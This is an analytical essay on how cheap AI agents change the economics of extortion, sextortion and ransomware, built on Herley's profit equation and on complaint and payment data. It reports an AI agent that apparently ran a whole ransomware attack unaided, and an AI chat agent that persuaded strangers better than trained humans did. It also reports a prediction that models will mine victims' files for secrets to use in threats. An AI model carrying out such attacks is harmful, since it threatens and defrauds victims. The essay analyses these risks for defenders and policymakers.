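# How cheap AI agents change the economics of extortion and harassment

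## What extortion, harassment and AI agents are

Extortion is the crime of getting money or some other concession from people by threatening to harm them if they refuse. The harm can be a beating, a ruined reputation, a prosecution or the loss of files a business needs to operate. Most people call it blackmail when the threat is to expose something embarrassing, and Nolo's *Extortion Definition*, an entry in an American legal reference, treats blackmail as one form of extortion. Harassment is harming someone, for example by flooding them with abuse, spreading their private pictures or frightening them, without offering to stop in return for payment.

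Both crimes have always taken the offender time. Someone had to pick a victim, learn enough to frighten them, write to them and deal with the replies, and a person has only so many hours for that. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, now do much of this work for little money. How far that changes extortion is partly an economic question, and there is data to help answer it. Victims file complaints, gangs use their own websites to name companies they have attacked, and Bitcoin payments leave a public record.

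### The line between extortion and harassment

The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), defines extortion as the unlawful extraction of money or property through intimidation, and harassment as repeated conduct that serves no legitimate purpose and is directed at a particular person to annoy, alarm or distress them. "Money or property" is a little too narrow, because some offenders demand additional intimate pictures, or obedience. A better test is whether the victim could end the threat by paying or complying. If not, it is harassment. In 2025 IC3 received 89,129 complaints of extortion, more than for any other crime except phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted company to get passwords or card details), and 21,557 of harassment or stalking.

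A stolen intimate image can be used for extortion or harassment. In August 2026 the FBI warned of offenders who break into people's accounts, take their intimate images and post or sell them along with names, phone numbers and usernames. Victims then often face harassment, stalking and demands for money. The two crimes differ in what the offender wants. Edwards and Hollely (2023), in *Online sextortion*, contrast blackmail over intimate images with "revenge porn", where a former partner releases the images out of spite and asks for nothing. *Crime script analysis for adult image-based sexual abuse* examines 18 New Zealand prosecutions of this retaliatory kind. An extortionist often has little to gain from carrying out the threat. According to WeProtect Global Alliance's *A web of deceit* (2024), a report on the financial extortion of children, 70 per cent of victims who ignore a demand for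 payment do not have their images distributed.

Extortion and harassment have different economics. An extortionist wastes effort on every target who doubts the threat, cannot afford the demand or does not know how to pay. A harasser does not face these problems because the aim is the harm itself.

### Four kinds of extortion

The kinds differ mostly in what the offender holds before making the threat.

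In bluff extortion, the offender has nothing to back up the threat, but mails it to many people and counts on a few believing it. From 2018 on, spammers sent emails in a dozen languages falsely claiming to have compromising photos or videos of the recipient. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) studied 4,340,736 such emails. The senders reused the same Bitcoin addresses across many of them, so they could hardly tell which recipient had paid. Bluffs can also target company executives. The FBI's *Mail Scam Targeting Corporate Executives Claims Ties to Ransomware* (2025) describes letters, sent by post, whose senders posed as a well-known gang, claimed to have stolen thousands of files and demanded between $250,000 and $500,000. SC Media, a security news site, reported that the FBI had found no connection between the senders and the gang.

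Sextortion is a threat to publish intimate images, real or forged, unless the victim pays or complies. Typically the victim meets someone online who seems to be about their own age, sends pictures, and then receives a demand. IC3 received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, and among victims who gave their age, people in their twenties were the largest group, at 22,061. Researchers often count the bluff emails as sextortion too, and the FBI's total may well include some. The Jerusalem Post's *FBI says artificial intelligence being used for 'sextortion' and harassment* reports a warning about offenders who doctor innocent pictures that people have posted or sent, and WeProtect Global Alliance adds that generative AI lets offenders make credible images without obtaining an intimate one.

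Data-theft extortion is a demand for money in return for not publishing stolen files. The victim's systems keep working, so backups don't help, and a company that pays gets only a promise that the files won't be published. In September 2025 the FBI issued an alert about two criminal groups that were stealing data for this purpose from companies' accounts with Salesforce, whose software many firms use to keep customer records.

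Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays a ransom. Akira was the strain reported most often in IC3's ransomware complaints for 2025. The ten most reported strains hit manufacturers, healthcare and government facilities hardest. Many gangs steal the files before locking them, so that a victim who can restore everything from backup still has a reason to pay. This is called double extortion, and Williams calls it the baseline for the trade in the 2025 opinion piece *Acting in Self-Defense*.

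### From choosing a victim to spending the money

Criminologists write out a crime as a script, scene by scene, to find where police or companies could interrupt it. The number of scenes varies with the crime and the researcher. The New Zealand study of retaliatory image abuse uses eight. *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet* (2023), a review of such scripts for online fraud, found that the different frauds shared three elements: communicating with the victim, recruiting helpers, and using money mules (people who pass criminal money through their own accounts). Six stages are enough to work out what an extortion costs the offender.

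The offender first chooses a victim, which may mean settling on one company or taking a whole list of email addresses. The offender then researches what the person or firm stands to lose and how much they could pay. The next stage is first contact. Edwards and Hollely analysed 23,705 reports that victims of webcam blackmail had made to Scam Survivors, an online support forum. Facebook was the most common meeting place, with 37% of answers, and among victims asked who had made the first approach, 81% named the offender. The conversation that follows can run from winning the victim's trust, before there is any threat, to haggling over the sum afterwards. Ransomware gangs offer live chat to guide victims through buying cryptocurrency, according to Williams. At the payment stage the victim hands over money, and at cash-out the criminal turns that payment into money they can spend.

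Few extortions go through every stage. Senders of bluff emails skip the research and the conversation. In ransomware and data theft, the gang has to break in before it can demand anything. One offender also doesn't have to do everything. The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Falling victim to ransomware* summarises research by Sifra Matthijsse and colleagues, based on 44 court documents and 10 expert interviews, which found that some gangs outsource parts of the process. Williams puts the usual split at 70% for the affiliates, who break in and negotiate, and 30% for the developers, who supply the software and the website. Stages that criminals buy from each other have prices that analysts can use.

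Edwards and Hollely also found that the offenders' tactics were highly standardised, even though the platforms they used changed over the decade. This is one reason to expect them to automate this crime, since routine work is the easiest to automate.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task of many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser, email or code. Unlike a chatbot, which answers one message and waits for the next, an agent works towards a goal its user sets, checking the result of each step before choosing the next, until it finishes or gets stuck. As of December 2026, agents can search the web and combine what they find, read through large collections of documents, write fluently in most major languages, write and run programs, and keep up a long correspondence. One operator can run many of them at once. Agents have also carried out attacks.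 Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, reports a case that the security company Sysdig investigated, in which an agent planned and executed the whole attack with no human directing it. Agents still make mistakes, and the large AI companies train their models to refuse criminal work, so an extortionist's costs include failures and workarounds as well as computing time.

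### Fixed and marginal cost

A Spanish teacher who records a course spends a month on it, whether ten people watch or ten thousand. That month is her fixed cost. Her marginal cost, the cost of serving one more student, is close to zero, but students can't ask a recording questions. She can answer questions in private lessons, but each new student takes another hour of her week, and once the week is full she has to turn people away.

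Extortionists have faced much the same choice, and the approach on record is to send bluff emails. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a million spam emails cost $100 to $500 to send, so threatening one more person costs between 0.01 and 0.05 cents. But everyone gets much the same message, and very few people respond to this sort of email. In one experiment they describe, 350 million emails advertising medicines led to 28 sales.

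A human offender who commits sextortion can respond to what each victim writes, but has to spend hours on each one, including the many who never pay. If each victim takes five hours, an offender working forty hours a week can handle only eight victims a week, even if they could reach thousands more.

An agent that can do the research and hold the conversation weakens this trade-off, because personal attention no longer takes up a person's time. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models make it possible to tailor attacks to each user. Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, describes what that could mean for ordinary people's computers, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Until now, criminals who got into a computer did the same thing to every victim, locking the files and asking for a ransom. Carlini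 expects them to use models to go through the files and threaten each owner with whatever that person most wants to hide. Carlini works at Anthropic, which sells such models, and his prediction isn't based on measurements. The economic logic is still sound as far as it goes, because nobody would pay a human to read a stranger's entire hard drive on the off chance of finding a secret worth $500.

Some costs remain because an offender still needs a way to receive money and a way to spend it, and an agent that writes good letters does not provide either.

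### What an analyst can estimate

We can describe the effect of cheaper attacks by whom attackers target, how many people and firms they attack, and how often victims pay. The payment rate is the share of extorted victims who pay, and it is hard to interpret unless we know which victims it covers. For example, we can infer almost nothing about how often teenagers pay from the rate among large companies that hired a negotiator.

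An analyst has to estimate the three together because they can move in opposite directions. If a gang attacks 1,000 people and 10% of them pay, it has 100 payers. If agents then let the gang attack 20,000 people, chosen less carefully, and only 1% pay, the payment rate has dropped by nine-tenths, but the number of payers has doubled to 200. Another 19,800 people have also had to deal with a threat.

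Different readers need different information about extortion and harassment. Insurers that cover ransoms mostly need payment rates and typical sums for firms of each size. Social networks and messaging services need the number of attempts, since an attempt that earns nothing can still terrify the victim. Payment firms see only the victims who pay, so they need an estimate of how much extortion they miss. Police largely need to know who the new targets will be and whether such people tend to report the crime. Legislators are usually choosing between proposed rules and want to know whether each would raise or lower these numbers.

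All of them can estimate a range and a direction, but not a precise forecast, partly because attackers and defenders keep changing what they do and partly because victims keep quiet. Matthijsse and colleagues asked 2,496 Dutch entrepreneurs who had never suffered a ransomware attack what they would do after one, and about 92% said they would contact the police. Among 189 who had suffered one, about 18% contacted the police, The Hague University of Applied Sciences reports.

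That gap leaves a wide range of plausible estimates. IC3 received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, which would mean about 7,200 attacks if half of all victims complained and about 36,000 if one in ten did. The Dutch reporting rate of 18% would give about 20,000, but it covers freelancers and small firms reporting to Dutch police, and US companies may behave differently. The FBI also warns that its ransomware loss figures are artificially low, because they leave out lost business and some victims report no figure. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues traced payments on the Bitcoin ledger and estimated that the bluff emails brought in about $1.3 million over 11 months, which they treat as a lower bound.

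It is easier to tell where AI agents would save more than to estimate how much they would save. A bluff email already costs a small fraction of a cent to send, so agents can save the sender almost nothing on sending it. For a sextortionist who talks to every victim by hand, agents could save hours per victim. The comparison holds whether the true figure is two hours or twenty.

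## Work out when a victim is worth attacking

A victim's payment easily covers the hours an extortionist spent on them. But the hours spent on people who argue, stall and never pay can make the business unprofitable. Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on how many of these people the extortionist deals with for each one who pays, and on how much each of them costs.

### The profit equation

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, expressed this choice as an equation in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). The paper is about email fraud, but the equation fits any crime in which each target takes effort and only some of them pay.

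Suppose an offender could approach N people. A share d of them, the victim density, are viable victims, meaning that they would pay. Each one brings in a gain of G, after the offender's costs. Anyone else the offender spends effort on is a false positive and costs C. Offenders need not attack everyone, so t stands for the share of viable people they attack, and f for the share of non-viable people they attack. Then:

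profit = N × [d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C]

d·t·G is the income from people who pay, and (1 − d)·f·C is the money lost on people who don't. Both are averages over the whole group, so multiplying each by N gives its total.

A victim is viable only if they believe the threat, have the money and manage to send it, and the offender can keep it. Wealth alone is not enough. Herley points out that everybody knows who the world's richest people are, yet attacking them is no sure path to wealth. A victim whose bank reverses the payment is also a false positive. G must also exclude the share paid to money mules and other helpers, so it can be well below the sum the victim sends.

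An offender who attacks everyone has t = 1 and f = 1, and makes a profit when d·G is larger than (1 − d)·C. Collecting the terms that contain d gives d·(G + C) > C, and therefore:

d > C / (G + C)

The break-even density is the share of people who must be viable targets for an attacker to recover the cost of failed attacks. In Herley's example, if that share is 1%, a successful attack has to bring in 99 times what a failed one costs.

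In an extortion example where G is $500 and C is $20 (roughly four hours of work at $5 an hour), the break-even density is 20/520, or 1 in 26. If an agent does the work and C falls to $0.20, the break-even density falls to 0.20/500.20, or about 1 in 2,500. The dollar figures are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

People in groups between those two densities become worth attacking as the cost of a failed attempt falls. In a group of 10,000 where 100 would pay, attacking everyone brings in $50,000. At $20 per failure, the offender loses $198,000 on the other 9,900 people and would do better to leave the group alone. At $0.20, the failures cost $1,980 and the offender keeps about $48,000, even though the victims are no richer or more gullible than before.

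The break-even density depends only on the ratio of C to G. An attack that yields $5,000 and costs $20 per failure breaks even at the same density as one that yields $500 and costs $2 per failure. So gangs could profit from spending days on a company long before agents existed, and cheaper labour matters more for small demands.

### Choosing whom to attack

Offenders who can tell which people are more likely to pay don't have to attack everyone. The break-even rule also applies to individuals, so an attack is worth making if the chance that this person pays is above C/(G + C). If each attack costs $20, an offender working down a list from most to least likely to pay would stop when the chance drops below 1 in 26. If each attack costs $0.20, the offender would stop at 1 in 2,500.

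How many people that includes depends on how good the offender's guesses are. Herley measures this by how often the offender would rate a randomly chosen viable person as a better prospect than a randomly chosen non-viable one. The table below applies his standard model to an offender who gets this right 90% of the time, assuming a population of a million people, of whom 1 in 1,000 is viable, and the same G of $500.

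| | C = $20 | C = $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people attacked (out of 1,000) | about 130 | about 920 |
| Non-viable people attacked (out of 999,000) | about 1,600 | about 344,000 |
| Share of attacked people who pay | about 7% | about 0.3% |
| Profit | about $32,000 | about $392,000 |

The number of payers rises sevenfold and profit twelvefold, while the number of people who are threatened but don't pay rises about 210-fold. Herley makes a similar point about spam, where the harm to people who never pay can be many times what the sender earns.

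Real offenders will do worse than the table suggests because they start without a good ranking of victims. They have to learn to recognize likely payers from past ones, and where payers are rare, finding enough examples means paying for an enormous number of failed attacks. Herley calls this a Catch-22. He calculates that if each attack costs $20 and 1 in 1,000 succeeds, a beginner has a 37% chance of failing in all of the first 1,000 attacks and ending up $20,000 in debt. An offender with little money therefore has to stick to near-certain prospects.

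At $0.20 an attack, the same run of 1,000 failures costs $200. People with no savings can afford to fail at that price, and offenders can afford to find out which victims pay. Both effects tend to increase the number of offenders and attempts, on top of the change in the break-even density.

### Why crude letters made sense

The title of Herley's 2012 paper refers to emails that promise a share of a fortune to anyone who helps move it and pays a fee. He found that 51% of the emails on a website that collects them named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named some other West African country. By then "Nigerian scam" was a common phrase, so naming Nigeria was a very poor choice for a sender who wanted as many replies as possible.

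Herley's explanation is that the senders wanted replies only from people who were likely to pay. Sending the email cost almost nothing, but a person had to answer every reply, often for weeks. Someone who replied, became suspicious and dropped out before paying was a false positive, and the time spent on them was wasted. An absurd story kept almost all of these people from replying, so the senders didn't have to spend time on them.

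Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a crude letter draws 100 replies, 10 of them from people who will eventually pay, and that a believable letter draws 2,000 replies, 30 of them from such people. With G at $500 and C at $20, the crude letter earns $3,200 and the believable one loses $24,400. With C at $0.20, the crude letter earns about $5,000 and the believable one about $14,600. Once agents answer the replies, attackers can earn more by sending letters that sensible readers might believe.

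There is good evidence that offenders who talk to victims by hand try not to waste time. According to *Victim as a Service* (2025), Nigerian scammers use a codeword to recognise one another early in a chat and avoid wasted effort. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked workers court strangers online for weeks before steering them into fake investments. The workers collect each person's job, age, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff only made contact and built trust.

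Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, start from Herley's explanation and argue that language models remove the labour limit it depends on. They also expect a larger pool of victims, because more people will fall for a subtle, flexible scammer than for an implausible story about a prince. In the equation, C falls and d rises.

A small experiment supports the claim about d. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was an AI agent. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the agent and 18% for the human. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and installing an app is a much smaller favour than sending money. Still, the agent kept strangers talking at least as well as a trained person did.

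C doesn't fall to zero, though, because a scammer who uses AI "will still spend tokens to hold every conversation" (*I Do Intend to Deliver*, 2026). Tokens are the units of text that AI companies charge for. Some insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model, but the interviews about AI date from late 2024 and 2025, and model prices have been falling. The insiders also said that senior staff always handled the final stage, when scammers ask the victim for large sums.

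That handover can cost more than all the automated conversation before it. Assume that the agent spends $0.20 on each false positive, and that 2% of them are handed to a person at a cost of $20 each. The average cost is then $0.20 + 2% × $20, or $0.60, and the break-even density is about 1 in 830 instead of 1 in 2,500. Counting only the cost of the model would make C too low by a factor of three.

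Defenders can also raise C by running agents that pose as victims. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models this contest, in which scammers look for cues in the conversation to tell decoys from real people. Each decoy that gets through is another false positive, and spending more on screening raises the scammer's cost for every other target.

### Why most people escaped individual attention

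The equation also explains why most people never received a serious, personal threat. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares an attacker who sends everyone the same message with one who works on people individually.

Herley uses the campaign of 350 million medicine emails, whose 28 sales brought in about $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800. For that money, an offender who spends an hour on each person, at the US minimum wage, can reach 386 people. To match the spammer's income, she has to earn roughly 900,000 times as much per person. Personal attention improves results by far less than that. In one experiment Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of people and personalised ones fooled 72%, which is 4.5 times as many.

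The rest has to come from choosing victims who are worth far more than average. That works only if wealth is concentrated in a few people and the offender can see who they are. A rich victim whose money is invisible from outside is as safe as a poor one. Concentrated wealth is common enough. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, because a small number of very rich people pull the average up. But this concentration also means that an offender who has to spend time or money on each attempt ignores nearly everyone. "Most users never see most attacks," Herley told a workshop in June 2010, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

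*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of people who use their dog's name as a password. Knowing the name may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts they would open are worth, so people with weak passwords escape this attack.

Agents weaken this protection by lowering the sum that makes a person worth attacking. If a person has a 1 in 100 chance of paying, G must be more than 99 times C, which is $1,980 when a failure costs $20 and $19.80 when it costs $0.20. On these assumptions, someone who could raise only $50 was not worth an afternoon of an extortionist's time, but is worth targeting with an agent.

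People have also been protected by having different weaknesses. Herley imagines 10,000 kinds of attack, each of which works on 1 person in 10,000, so that everyone is vulnerable to exactly one. Even with a gain 20 times the cost, and an offender who ranks prospects correctly 90% of the time, the most profitable strategy reaches fewer than 1% of people, because finding out who is vulnerable to what would waste too much effort. Much of what people would pay to hide varies in the same way, since an email that one person wants kept secret may be harmless to another. If agents can fit the threat to the person, as Carlini and colleagues expect, an offender could treat thousands of small opportunities as one large one. That would raise d directly, and an analyst who changed only C would miss it.

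### Punishment, rivals and wary victims

Herley's equation describes a single offender who runs no risk of arrest and whose victims never learn. All three simplifications make crime look more profitable than it is, and they matter more as C falls.

Let s be the expected punishment for each person attacked, meaning the chance that the attack leads to an arrest multiplied by the amount the offender would pay to avoid one. Offenders bear this risk whether or not the victim pays, so the break-even density becomes (C + s)/(G + C). If there is one arrest for every 50,000 people attacked and an offender would pay $100,000 to avoid it, s is $2. When C is $20, the break-even density barely changes, from 1 in 26 to 1 in 24. When C is $0.20, it goes from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 227, because expected punishment is now the offender's largest cost, at ten times C.

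This only holds if the risk of arrest grows with the number of people attacked. It may not, because police who receive a thousand similar complaints might open one investigation. The risk seems tiny at present anyway. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of the people who run romance-baiting scams are ever caught. At odds of 1 in 2,000, even an offender who would give a million dollars to avoid prison faces an expected punishment worth $500 over a whole career, which is one payment in the example. Herley's assumption that the risk is negligible looks about right for scammers, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) suggests that AI could lower it further. If attacks become harder to trace to a person, more people will be willing to risk them.

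As more offenders join in, they have to share the same viable victims. In the group where 1 person in 1,000 would pay, if each payer pays only once, two equally good offenders who each attack everybody will find 1 payer per 2,000 threats and make a profit at $0.20 a failure. With three offenders, the figure is 1 in 3,000 and all three lose money, while everyone in the group gets three threats. Some offenders will drop out or become choosier, so competition limits profits long before it brings the number of threats back to where it was. Assuming that each victim pays only once understates what offenders can earn. Herley notes that people who have fallen for one scam may be more likely to fall for a related one, and an extortionist can ask someone who has paid once to pay again.

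Finally, G falls as victims learn. If people hear that paying rarely makes an extortionist go away, some will stop paying, which lowers d, and the rest will haggle or send less. A drop in G from $500 to $100 raises the break-even density at $0.20 from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) observes that attacks that reach millions of people speed this up, because they alert defenders and tempt other criminals to join in. So the first few months of a new kind of extortion are a poor guide to what it will earn later. How fast people will learn about agents is harder to guess, because it is much easier to warn the public about one email that everybody receives than about a threat that differs for each recipient.

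### Cheap attempts still mostly fail

A low C, the cost of a failed attack, does not make an attack more likely to work, because it doesn't affect whether a given person believes a threat, has savings or tells a friend before paying. The best evidence is spam, which has been nearly free to send for decades and nearly always fails. The campaign with 28 sales had one success for every 12.5 million emails, and the sender could carry on because each email cost so little. At the break-even density of 1 in 2,500, an offender can fail 2,499 times for each success and still cover the costs.

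Agents may also raise the success rate by writing better messages or choosing better victims, but that claim needs its own evidence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much AI raises the number of attacks separately from how much it lets attackers move up to larger targets. An analyst should likewise estimate t, d and C separately. Multiplying today's payment rate by a hundred times as many attempts would also be a mistake, because the payment rate in the table above falls by a factor of 27 when the offender reaches further down the list.

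The cost of an attack is never quite zero. In a 2016 paper, Herley argues that if any attack were free, criminals would aim it at everybody constantly, and there would be far more spam than there is. He thinks cost is the main limit on attackers, and that much of it comes after the break-in. Criminals can steal bank passwords by the million, but they need mules to move the money, and each mule can make only one or two transfers before the bank starts reversing them. Extortion has an advantage here because victims make the payment themselves, often in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment. Extortionists still have to turn the cryptocurrency into spendable cash.

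Cheaper attacks can also raise profits only so far. In the group of a million, the 1,000 viable people are worth $500,000 in total, and an offender with a cost of $0.20 already makes about $392,000 from them. Cutting the cost by another factor of a hundred could raise that profit by at most 28%, but it could nearly triple the number of people the offender threatens without gaining anything, from 344,000 to almost a million.

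## Measure what extortion earns now

To estimate what agents will change, an analyst needs to know how much money each kind of extortion brings in now and how many people it reaches. No single organization counts this. Complaints, bank reports, the Bitcoin ledger and the leak sites where gangs name their victims each miss something different. Two US government figures for ransomware in 2024 differ by a factor of 59.

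### What spam earned

The figure of 28 sales from 350 million medicine emails comes from a 2008 experiment by Kanich and colleagues, which Paquet-Clouston and colleagues summarise. The researchers infiltrated a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that send spam without their owners' knowledge, and tracked the sales from its emails for 26 days. The sales totalled $2,731.88, or about $8 per million emails.

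Renting a botnet would have cost far more than that. A few years later, other researchers found prices of $100 to $500 per million emails for a different botnet. At those prices, sending 350 million emails would have cost between $35,000 and $175,000, and a renter would have lost at least 92% of the money. Chance could have changed a number as small as 28 sales, but even 40 would have brought in less than $4,000.

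So this campaign was profitable only for someone who could send spam for under $8 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues concluded that the people who collected the email addresses, ran the botnet and sent the messages probably belonged to one organisation. Other campaigns did better, and in a later study the same researchers estimated that spam earned $400,000 to $1 million a month for each sales programme behind it.

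A bluff can cover the rental price more easily than a medicine advert because the sender asks for more money and has nothing to ship. Emails that IBM researchers examined in 2018 demanded $250 to $550, while the average medicine order was about $98. One $500 payment covers the rent on one to five million emails. The medicine campaign got one buyer per 12.5 million emails, so a bluff has to succeed at 2.5 to 12.5 times that rate to cover its rent.

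### What bluff extortion earns

Paquet-Clouston and colleagues measured bluffs by tracing the payments victims made. Between October 2018 and February 2019, an email security service called Virusfree saved every message that mentioned Bitcoin, looked like spam and came from a known botnet. The researchers grouped the 4.34 million relevant emails by wording into 35 campaigns and extracted the 12,533 Bitcoin addresses where victims were told to send money. Only 245 of these addresses had ever received a payment. The researchers then searched the Bitcoin ledger for other addresses with the same owner, removed payments that looked unrelated and added up the rest.

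The extortion campaigns earned an estimated total of at least $1.3 million over 11 months, or roughly $120,000 a month. A single owner probably controlled the money from most of them. If everyone who paid sent between $250 and $550, there were about 2,400 to 5,200 payers.

These figures can't show how much each email earned. Virusfree had blocked all 4.34 million emails, so the money came from people who received other emails containing the same addresses. IBM's researchers found one address in 3 million messages, and nobody knows how many messages there were in all. The emails also span less than five months, while the payments span eleven. Dividing the revenue by the 4.34 million emails therefore gives a meaningless result of 30 cents per email, or $300,000 per million, which is nearly 40,000 times what the medicine emails earned.

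At rental prices of $100 to $500 per million emails, the $1.3 million in revenue would have paid for between 2.6 billion and 13 billion emails. Even at the highest price, the senders made a profit if they sent fewer than 2.6 billion.

### What ransomware and data theft earn

Chainalysis, a company that sells cryptocurrency tracing, publishes the most widely quoted ransomware total. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) reports about $820 million in traced payments during 2025, 8% less than the $892 million the company now reports for 2024. The number of claimed victims rose by 50% that year, according to eCrime.ch, which tracks leak sites. Traced payments per claimed victim therefore fell by 39% (0.92/1.5 = 0.61).

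This overstates the drop, because Chainalysis has had an extra year to find payments made in 2024. Its first estimate for that year was $813 million. Between the first estimates for 2024 and 2025, revenue rose by 1% and revenue per claimed victim fell by 33%. Chainalysis expects its 2025 total to eventually approach or exceed $900 million, which would also make the fall in revenue per claimed victim about a third.

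The median payment moved the other way, rising from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. The median is the middle payment when all are ranked by size, so a few enormous ransoms would barely change it, but it can rise a lot when small payments disappear. Suppose that in one year six victims pay $10,000 each and four pay $200,000 each. The median is $10,000 and the total is $860,000. If five of the six small payers refuse the next year and everyone else pays the same, the median rises to $200,000 and the total falls to $810,000, although no victim has paid more.

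Something like this probably explains part of the rise in the median. If every payment had grown as much as the median did, an 8% drop in revenue would have required 80% fewer payments, in a year when gangs claimed many more victims. The mix of gangs matters too, because some ask for far more than others. The median was $32,500 for incidents involving the Phobos strain and $411,283 for Hive, according to FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025). FinCEN is the US Treasury bureau to which banks and other financial firms must report suspicious transactions. A year with less Phobos and more Hive would have a higher median even if neither gang changed its demands.

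There are three main sources for 2024, and they give very different pictures.

| Source | What it counts | Volume | Money | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Payments traced on public ledgers, worldwide | – | $892 million | $12,738 |
| FinCEN | Suspicious payments reported by financial firms | 1,476 incidents | $734 million | $155,257 |
| FBI | Complaints from victims | 3,156 complaints | $12.5 million | – |

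The FBI received reports of more than twice as many cases as FinCEN, but those reports recorded less than 2% as much money. A company that files a complaint with the FBI can leave the loss blank, whereas a firm that handles a ransom payment knows the amount. FinCEN's total is too high in some respects, because it includes attempted payments and a report can cover transactions unrelated to the ransom. It also leaves out any 2024 incident that a bank reported after 1 February 2025, when the data stop.

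FinCEN and Chainalysis both put ransomware payments in 2023 at about $1.1 billion, and the Chainalysis figure appears in ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. FinCEN relies on reports from firms under US rules, while Chainalysis traces payments worldwide, so both totals could be right only if nearly every ransom in the world passed through a firm that reports to the US Treasury. FinCEN's total is probably too high or Chainalysis's too low.

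The medians differ because the sources cover different victims. A payment of a few hundred dollars to recover family photographs appears on the ledger, but the victim's bank may never learn that it was a ransom. Sophos, a security company, gives a median payment of $769,000 in its 2026 survey of companies, about 13 times Chainalysis's median for 2025. The median demand in the survey was lower, at $698,000, probably because every victim receives a demand but only some pay, so the two medians cover different companies. The Sophos payment figure is a poor basis for estimating losses at a small firm, as Chainalysis's is for a large company.

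There is no separate total for data-theft extortion. FinCEN's definition of ransomware includes demands for money to keep stolen files private, and Chainalysis counts payments to gangs that both encrypt files and threaten to leak them. One of these gangs, Cl0p, used a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's business software to extort hundreds of organisations in 2025. Analysts can treat $820 million as the combined revenue from both kinds of extortion, but adding a separate sum for data theft would count some payments twice.

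Chainalysis published its 2025 total in February 2026, so a comparable figure for 2026 is unlikely before early 2027. Until then, leak sites give a partial view. They listed 4,641 claimed victims in the first half of 2026, up from 4,381 a year earlier, according to a count by the security company Bitdefender reported in Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026).

### What individuals lose

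The main source of data on extortion of individuals is complaints. The FBI received 48,223 extortion complaints in 2023, 86,415 in 2024 and 89,129 in 2025. Reported losses rose from $74.8 million in 2023 to $143.2 million in 2024, then fell to $122.5 million in 2025. The average reported loss in 2025 was $1,374 per complaint.

The FBI also breaks down sextortion by age. The last column of this table divides losses by complaints.

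| Age | Complaints, 2025 | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1.3 million | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7.3 million | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8.1 million | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6.5 million | $835 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6.2 million | $1,204 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14.9 million | $2,433 |

People over 60 made a tenth of these complaints and suffered a third of the losses. Offenders evidently take more from people who have more, even though they reach far more young people. The average losses include people who complained but paid nothing, so they are not typical payments. A loss of $115 per complaint could mean that one teenager in ten paid $1,150 or that half of them paid $230.

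The FBI tagged 1,764 of the 2025 extortion complaints, about 2%, as referring to AI, with losses of $2.9 million. The share that involved AI could be much higher, because victims can only report AI that they notice, and someone chatting with a well-written fake profile can't easily tell whether a person or an AI is typing.

For children, the best count comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. NCMEC (2026) received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024. By August 2026 it had already received more than 40,000, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion*, an Associated Press story. At that pace the year would end with 60,000 or more. Reports are rising in Britain too. The Internet Watch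 Foundation (IWF), a charity that gets child abuse images taken down, has already received more sextortion reports through its service for children in 2026 than in all of 2025, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

Changes in reporting account for some of these movements. Most NCMEC reports come from online platforms. The REPORT Act, a 2024 US law, made platforms report the online enticement of children as they do abuse images, which raises NCMEC's overall counts. Encryption lowers them, because platforms can't report messages they can't read. NCMEC told the Associated Press that encryption contributed to a 19% drop in reports in 2024. Nobody has separated these effects from changes in the crime itself, so the rise in sextortion between 2024 and 2025 could have been larger or smaller than the 39% rise in reports.

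### How many victims never report

Children who tell nobody appear in the data only if a platform notices the extortion. Of the members of the public who reported to NCMEC and gave their relationship to the victim, 94% were the child or a parent.

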